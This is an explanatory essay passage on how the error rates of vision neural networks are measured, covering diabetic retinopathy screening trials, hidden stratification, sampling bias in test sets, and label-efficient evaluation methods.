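IDx-DR was originally closer to classical machine vision. Its programmers wrote mathematical descriptions of lesions, which are visible signs of disease such as small bleeds and fatty deposits, and a learned program combined the results. According to an article by the American Academy of Ophthalmology, replacing those descriptions with small neural networks raised specificity on a laboratory collection of images from about 60% to 87%, with no significant change in sensitivity. Engineers knew what the original detectors were designed to find, but they couldn't calculate how many healthy retinas have similar features, so the older version would have needed a clinical trial just as much as the neural one.

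The version in the trial still detects each type of lesion separately. Google's network instead learns to grade retinopathy from the whole image, as Retina Today's *Is automated interpretation of DR images in our future* explains, and is given no description of a bleed. It was trained on more than 128,000 images and achieved a sensitivity above 96% on two test sets, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026).

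*Catastrophic Failure in Image-Based Convolutional Neural Network Algorithms for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lynch, Shah and colleagues, 2017) tested whole-image networks on photographs of diseased eyes after changing a small number of pixels in ways eye doctors could not see. The networks classified the altered eyes as free of disease more than half the time, and different networks made the same mistake. A follow-up, *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images* (Shah, Lynch and colleagues, 2018), found that such changes caused errors significantly more often in whole-image networks than in systems built from lesion detectors.

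The researchers had a commercial interest in this result. Abràmoff worked on both studies, and three of the second study's nine authors were IDx employees. The changes were designed to make networks fail and would almost never occur by chance, so the results are little guide to error rates in a clinic. But they show that a whole-image network's answer can depend on details that no doctor would consider relevant.

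Lesion detectors make errors easier to investigate. IDx-DR had higher specificity in patients over 65, and Abràmoff and colleagues suspect that it mistakes a shiny membrane, common in younger eyes, for fatty deposits. Engineers can test the detector for fatty deposits on photographs of young, healthy eyes, but they would still need patients to find out how often the complete system is wrong.

### Rejected photographs in Thailand and Germany

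A quality check prevents some wrong answers by giving no answer, as the rejection rules for low confidence scores do. How often it gives no answer depends on the clinic. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used Google's system at 11 clinics in Thailand. They found a conflict between the image quality the system required and the quality the clinics could provide.

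MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that nurses often took photographs in poor light while screening dozens of patients an hour, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays. A larger test set of clear photographs would not have revealed these problems.

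The network itself could still work well in Thailand. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening retinopathy among 7,651 patients followed at nine Thai sites between 2018 and 2020. Specialists also checked every image as a precaution.

IDx-DR had a similar problem in a German diabetes hospital, where only 63.4% of 875 patients received a result (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026, *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*). Staff could not obtain pictures of 10.5%, and the software rejected the pictures of another 26.1%. The study did not allow eye drops or new pictures after a rejection, and some patients had their pictures taken with a different camera. In the American trial, 64.7% of participants completed the photographs at the first attempt, so much of the difference between the studies' final rates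 probably comes from the lack of retakes and drops.

In diabetic eye screening, engineers can identify factors that lead to failure even though the software is neural. Only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm received a result, and cataracts and older age also made failure more likely. Practice mattered too, as one student's share of unusable pictures fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

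Staff could not get pictures of 37% of the patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, more than three times the overall rate. A sensitivity calculated only from patients with results therefore leaves out many of the people who most need treatment, so a clinic has to refer patients without a result to a specialist.

A quality check can also be too lenient. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested another system at a health centre in Moga, India. The system's quality check accepted 92% of the eyes that human graders considered impossible to assess. The system's sensitivity was 99.6% for retinopathy but only 26.5% for macular oedema (9 of 34 affected eyes).

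The measured sensitivity of a screening system can depend on how disease is defined. When researchers tested IDx-DR on Dutch patients, its sensitivity was 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025). Testing more patients would narrow the margin of error around each figure but would not determine which criteria to use.

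### Hidden stratification

The Indian system's low sensitivity for macular oedema was visible because the researchers reported it separately. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied the effects of hidden stratification, the presence of unlabelled groups in which a system does badly.

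Their clearest example is a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its overall AUROC was 0.87, but a radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether the patient had a drain. AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The network had apparently learned to use the drain as a shortcut, like the networks that relied on texture in ImageNet photographs. Patients without a drain are the ones who need the diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

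The average hid this because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains. Suppose a network finds 95% of cases with drains and 60% of those without. Its overall sensitivity is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%

In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, it would be 60%.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such groups. Experts can list and label subgroups in advance, but they may leave out an important one. They can also look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare group. Software can also cluster images by the numbers the network computes internally and look for clusters with many errors. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error one. It failed to separate the known subgroups in X-rays of bones and joints.

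Newer studies describe the same problem. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) found that networks were more likely to miss abnormalities in mammograms when the breast tissue looked distorted, even after accounting for breast density, race and age. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that sorting results by recorded patient data cannot reveal failures caused by image characteristics that nobody recorded.

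Checking subgroups also takes many more patients. If a group makes up 5% of diseased patients, measuring sensitivity in that group as precisely as the IDx-DR trial measured it overall would take nearly 4,000 diseased patients, or about 16,000 participants. Archives can supply such numbers. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of EyeArt, a rival system, on 101,710 consecutive visits to 404 clinics. But the records must be good enough to identify the groups, and *Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening* (2023) found missing data and impossible values in the archive it used.

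### What American regulators require

The current US rule for retinal screening software, in eCFR's *Title 21*, sets no minimum number of patients. Makers must report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, test the software under the conditions in which clinics will use it, and measure how much results vary with the user and the camera. They must also train users to take good pictures and test whether the training works.

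The rule also forbids treating several images of one patient as independent without good reason. If errors in a person's two eyes have a correlation of 0.8, 1,000 eyes from 500 people count as only about 556 independent tests. The IDx-DR trial avoided this problem by counting patients instead of eyes.

Makers also need a plan that states which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. IDx-DR's maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, ran a new study at eight practices in 2023 when it adapted the system to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the study. The handheld camera covers less of the retina and produces lower-contrast images, so the maker could not use the original 819 results to establish how often the new version would miss disease.

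## The argument that no test set can be large enough

The IDx-DR trial recruited patients from clinics like those that would later use the system. Developers test most vision systems on images gathered less carefully, often from search engines. *Deep Nets* (Yuille and Liu, 2018) argues that there are too many possible images for any such test to be adequate. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that the images are almost never a random sample, so adding more cannot help. Only the argument about sampling holds for estimating an average error rate.

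### 10^39 pictures of one object

Yuille and Liu imagine a graphics program that draws a single object. Thirteen settings control the picture, including the camera's position, the lighting and the object's texture. If each setting can take 1,000 values, the program can draw

1,000^13 = 10^39

different pictures. A person sees about a billion images a year. Real scenes are more varied still, because objects can hide one another in an enormous number of ways. Yuille and Liu conclude that testing on a finite number of random images becomes impractical.

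But the number of possible images hardly affects how well a random sample measures an average. If a system errs on a fraction p of N possible images, the random error in a test on n of them has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − n/N)

N appears only in the second factor, which is almost exactly 1 when N is large. For an error rate of 1% and 10,000 random images, the margin of error is 0.194 percentage points if there are a million possible images and 0.195 if there are 10^39. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) compares this to tasting soup. If the cook has stirred it well, a spoonful is enough, whatever the size of the pot.

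There are too many combinations to test them all. Even with only ten levels per setting, 13 settings make 10^13 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 3 × 10^15 images. Whether this matters depends on how many settings must take particular values together to cause a failure. Suppose engineers generate 30,000 images, choosing one of the ten levels at random for each setting, and the network always fails when a certain combination of values occurs in some of the settings.

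| Settings that must coincide | Pictures expected to show the failure | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 30 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 4 | 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 97% |

So 30,000 pictures would almost certainly reveal any failure that depends on two or three settings, even though they cover a tiny fraction of the combinations. They would usually miss failures that need five or six settings to coincide. Many known failures are of the simpler kind, such as TaxiNet's afternoon errors, which depended mainly on the time of day and the clouds.

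In another example from Yuille and Liu, researchers moved a simulated camera around a sofa, changing only its direction and height. They scored a detection network from 0 to 1 on how reliably it found the sofa. With the camera raised by 30 degrees, the network scored 1.00 from directions of 135 and 225 degrees but only 0.59 from 180 degrees, halfway between them. With the camera raised by 60 degrees, one score fell to 0.10. It took just 14 viewpoints to find this weakness, but engineers could not have predicted the score of 0.59 from the perfect scores on either side.

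A classical system could also receive any of the 10^39 pictures. Its engineers can skip most of them only if they know how errors vary with the settings. For instance, if they knew that errors never fall as any setting gets worse, they would only need to test the combination with every setting at its worst.

### Looking for weak points

Since nobody can test every combination, Yuille and Liu want testers to look for weak points, as engineers do with aircraft and complex software. An ordinary test measures average performance, but in driving or cancer diagnosis the worst cases may matter more. For example, a dataset for driverless cars will almost never contain a baby sitting in the road.

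This works best when testers already know a few causes of failure. For stereo vision, researchers have used computer graphics to make surfaces shinier or remove texture step by step and see which algorithms still work. Yuille and Liu concede that for most visual tasks it is very hard to identify a few such causes. They suggest a broader search in which a program covers parts of an object or changes its physical properties in ways that would hardly affect a person's performance. Such a search can prove that a weakness exists but not how often it will cause errors in use, and a search that finds nothing may have missed a weakness.

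Yuille and Liu also make an exception for medical images, where they expect neural networks to do very well because the surroundings vary little. The pancreas, for example, is always very close to the duodenum. The same reasoning applies to a bottling line, where the factory can hold most conditions fixed and leave far fewer combinations to test. But a stable layout does not remove every source of error. The chest drains misled an X-ray network even though the images showed the same part of the body and were taken in much the same way.

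### Why most test sets are not random samples

Goldman and Tsotsos accept that a random sample gives accurate results, but they object that hardly anyone has one, because nobody can list all the images a system might be given and draw from that list. Dataset makers usually choose classes, decide how many images they want in each, and fill the quotas from search engines or with their own cameras. Sunny scenes may be easier to collect than dark ones, and people who know they are being photographed may pose. An image that is not on the internet cannot enter a dataset collected there.

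Meng worked out how much damage this does. For any sample, however someone chose it,

measured error rate − true error rate = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is at most 0.5, and ρ is the correlation, across all possible images, between whether an image is in the test set and whether the system gets it wrong. If collectors tend to miss difficult images, ρ is negative and the test makes the system look too good. The formula needs no assumptions, because it only rewrites the difference between two averages.

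In a random sample, the typical size of ρ is about 1/√N, which cancels the N in the middle term and leaves the familiar σ/√n. Without random selection, nothing guarantees that ρ will be this small.

Meng estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for people who said in a large survey before the 2016 US election that they would vote for Donald Trump. Even a correlation this small makes answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

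In a later example, *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) reports that a survey with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of US adults with a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by 17 percentage points.

### The example with half of all images

Goldman and Tsotsos use a squared version of the formula:

expected squared error = (average of ρ²) × (N − n)/n × σ²

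They then suppose that a test set contains half of all possible images and that ρ is about 0.1. The middle term is 1 and σ² is at most 1/4, so the expected squared error is at most 0.01 × 1/4 = 0.0025. Taking the square root gives a typical error of at most five percentage points. A random sample of 100 images would be as accurate.

From this they conclude that a test set must contain at least half of all possible images to estimate the true accuracy to within five points. If there are 10^20 possible images, the test set would need 5 × 10^19, far more than anyone will ever collect.

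This conclusion does not follow, because ρ cannot stay at 0.1 when the sample is a tiny part of the population. With a million test images out of 10^20, the first formula would give an error of

0.1 × √(10^14) × 0.5 = 500,000

or 50 million percentage points, when no error rate can be wrong by more than 100. Correlation has an upper limit that depends on the sampling fraction. If the system gets half of all images wrong, the limit for a sample smaller than half the population is

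|ρ| ≤ √(n/(N − n))

For a test set of a million images out of 10^20, the correlation can be at most one ten-millionth. A correlation of 0.1 would require a test set of about 1% of all images, or 10^18. Goldman and Tsotsos state this limit shortly before the example, but do not apply it to the smaller test sets they discuss next.

Part of their argument is still correct, because a test set's size alone does not guarantee accuracy. Putting the limit into the first formula cancels the middle term and leaves σ, so the error could be as large as 50 points whether the test set has a thousand images or a billion. A small, carefully chosen test set may be very accurate, but testers cannot calculate ρ from the test images, because it depends on the images they did not collect.

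### A bias that more images cannot remove

Suppose 2% of the images a system meets are hard, and it gets half of them wrong. It errs on 0.1% of the others. Its true error rate is

0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 1.1%

Now suppose the people who build the test set are only a tenth as likely to collect a hard image as an easy one, perhaps because they work in daylight. Hard images then make up 0.2% of the test set instead of 2%, and the measured error rate is

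0.002 × 50% + 0.998 × 0.1% = 0.2%

| Test images | Errors expected | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.02–0.72% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.12–0.31% |
| 1 million | 2,016 | 0.19–0.21% |
| 100 million | 201,600 | 0.201–0.203% |

None of these intervals contains the true rate of 1.1%. More images make the result look more certain without making it more accurate, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox. A random sample of 135 images would have the same typical error as the largest of these test sets, about 0.9 percentage points.

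The correlation, ρ, is a poor guide to how serious this bias is. For the million-image test set, drawn from 10^20 possible images, it is about −0.00000001. A better guide is how much less often collectors gather hard images than the system will encounter them.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the vaccination study, objects that ρ leaves out errors that do not come from sampling. Wrong labels are an obvious example in an image test. If a system gets one image in 1,000 wrong and the labellers get one in 500 wrong, most of the recorded errors will be the labellers' mistakes.

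### Correcting the proportions

If testers know which images are hard and how common they are in use, they can correct the average by weighting. About 20 of the 10,000 test images are hard, and the system gets about ten of them wrong. Giving this group a weight of 2% brings the estimate back to 1.1%, with a margin of about 0.4 points. The margin is wide because it depends almost entirely on those 20 images.

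The method needs outside information on how often hard images occur, and Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that such information is available for most vision tasks. The method also fails if some hard images never enter the test set, or if testers do not know what makes an image hard.

Sometimes a real random sample is possible. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of collecting every X-ray a hospital takes in a year. If the hospital's X-rays change little from year to year, these images can represent next year's, but using them for a neighbouring hospital also requires assuming that its X-rays are similar. A bottling company can run the camera for several weeks before the network starts rejecting anything, saving pictures at random moments. The sampling argument is therefore weakest for a fixed camera on a known production line and strongest for a product that customers will use in places its developers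 have never seen.

### Getting more from each label

Once a factory has a random collection of pictures, its main cost is labelling them. Several methods reduce the number of labels needed, but they all estimate the error rate on that collection. If hard images are ten times too rare in it, all their estimates will converge to 0.2%.

In stratified sampling, testers sort the unlabelled images into groups and label a random sample from each. The more the groups differ in error rate, the more labels this saves. In the example with 2% hard images, labelling each group in proportion to its size takes 55 labels to match the precision of a plain random sample of 100. Taking about 24% of the labels from the hard group reduces the number needed to about 15.

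Testers therefore need a way to predict, before labelling, which pictures the system will get wrong. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) used confidence scores for this, either from the network under test or from a more accurate one. They estimated the accuracy of an image-language model on many collections of pictures, each divided into ten groups. The best methods needed about a tenth as many labels as random sampling on CIFAR-10, and about a fifth as many on photographs of car models. They saved no labels on DMLab Frames, because the scores were much the same for right and wrong answers.

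Sampling in proportion to group size was never worse than plain random sampling, but taking extra labels from the groups expected to vary most was sometimes worse. On one collection of images, the second method took too few labels from those with the highest confidence scores, where the model still made a fair number of errors. Fogliato and colleagues warn that the savings may shrink on unfamiliar kinds of images, where scores predict errors less well.

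Active testing goes further and chooses individual pictures. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026) distinguishes it from active learning, which selects pictures to improve training. In a common version, a second model predicts where the network will do badly, and testers are more likely to label those pictures. To keep the average fair, a picture with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much. A picture that the second model wrongly rates as safe has little chance of selection, so if it is selected and the network gets it wrong, the error counts heavily and can distort the result.

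Active testing, which selects the test images to label, can give less accurate estimates than choosing them at random. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) estimated the average loss of image classifiers, a penalty that is highest for confident errors. With up to 500 labels, plain active testing was less accurate than random sampling on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They attribute this to poor loss predictions from the second model that active testing uses to select images.

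Their own method also uses cheap labels from another network. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the basic formula for combining a few human labels with many machine labels. In its simplest form,

estimated error rate = machine's rate on the unlabelled pictures + (human rate − machine's rate) on the labelled pictures

Suppose a second network checks 100,000 pictures and flags errors in 0.8% of them. On another 1,000 pictures, people find 11 errors and the second network flags seven. The corrected estimate is 0.8% + (1.1% − 0.7%) = 1.2%. Even if the second network is badly biased, the human labels correct for its bias on average, provided the 1,000 pictures are a random sample from the same collection.

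The reduction in human labels needed depends on how closely the machine labels match the human ones. With a very large collection and the best weighting, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the number of human labels by 81%, but 0.5 cuts it by only 25%. If both networks have learned the same shortcut, they will give the same wrong answers, and the machine labels will be little help with those errors.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combined machine labels with active testing and did better than random sampling on both sets of images, except in one setting on Tiny-ImageNet, where the results were only as good. But these methods are for measuring errors that do occur. If people find no errors in the labelled pictures, the usual formulas can give a margin of error close to zero, which would be far too small. The factory then has to go back to the rule of three and the 3,000 labelled pictures it requires.

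### Neuron coverage

Software testers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run. Neuron coverage applies this idea to a neural network by measuring how many of its internal units, or combinations of units, the test images activate. It needs no labels, but it assumes that the units correspond to the conditions that matter.

Goldman and Tsotsos cite early experiments that found no significant correlation between coverage measures and a network's performance or its resistance to images designed to fool it. They also point out that high coverage may only mean that the test images share the biases of the training images. For example, the bottle photographs that let a network rely on the time of day could activate every unit without revealing that shortcut.

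### Tests generated from written requirements

Engineers can specify some things a neural network must do, even though nobody writes down its internal rules. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) turns such requirements into test images. One requirement is that the car must not accelerate if another vehicle is in the same lane and less than 10 metres ahead.

The method starts with a glossary of conditions, such as "in the same lane". Software labels the training images with these terms, and an image generator learns from the images that meet the first half of the requirement. The generator then produces new images, and a program checks whether the network's response to each one satisfies the second half. Nobody has to label the new images by hand, because the requirement already defines which responses are acceptable.

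Mozumder and colleagues wrote 19 requirements for networks that read digits, recognise glasses on faces or drive a simulated car. They tested each requirement with 1,000 generated images, repeated the tests ten times, and found failures for 17 of the 19. On average, 91.9% of the generated images met the intended conditions.

Some of these failures reflected flaws in the test more than in the network. The driving network often failed to slow down for a red light, but in many of the pictures the light was far down the road, so the requirement needed a maximum distance. Another requirement was for the car to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres. In all 30 failures the researchers examined, a vehicle was too close because the generator had not learned the distance properly. After they removed training images with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead, only one of 1,000 new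 tests failed, and that image was also wrong.

The reported false positive rates, all below 11.5%, can therefore mislead. They are percentages of all tests, not of failures. For the green-light requirement, the rate was 11.3%, although every failure examined was a false positive.

For the same reason, the method is better at finding faults than at proving low error rates. If 8% of the images do not show what they should, a run of 3,000 images without a failure contains only about 2,760 tests of the requirement. The generator may also produce conditions in different proportions from those on real roads. Above all, someone has to think of a condition and have training images of it before the method can test it. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes a way to control generated test images without a specially prepared dataset, which reduces the need for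 training images, but someone still has to think of the conditions.

### Judging how a network decides

Goldman and Tsotsos would rather judge a network by how it reaches its answers. A network that recognises a banana by its yellow colour and curved shape deserves more trust than the ship detector that responds to water. They argue that nobody should use a network where safety is critical until people can understand why it makes a given decision.

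This would deal with shortcuts directly, but it requires a reliable way to tell what a network responds to, which Goldman and Tsotsos leave to future work. It also requires people to agree on which reasons are good, which Goldman and Tsotsos acknowledge is subjective. Evidence about a network's reasons often comes from test images too. For instance, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that mixed shapes and textures, and these revealed only the preference they were designed to test.

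Even a complete explanation of how a vision system works would not give its error rate. Engineers understand every step of the bottle-cap check and can calculate the brightness at which white foam would pass for a cap. But they still have to look at bottles to find out how often foam that bright appears on the line.
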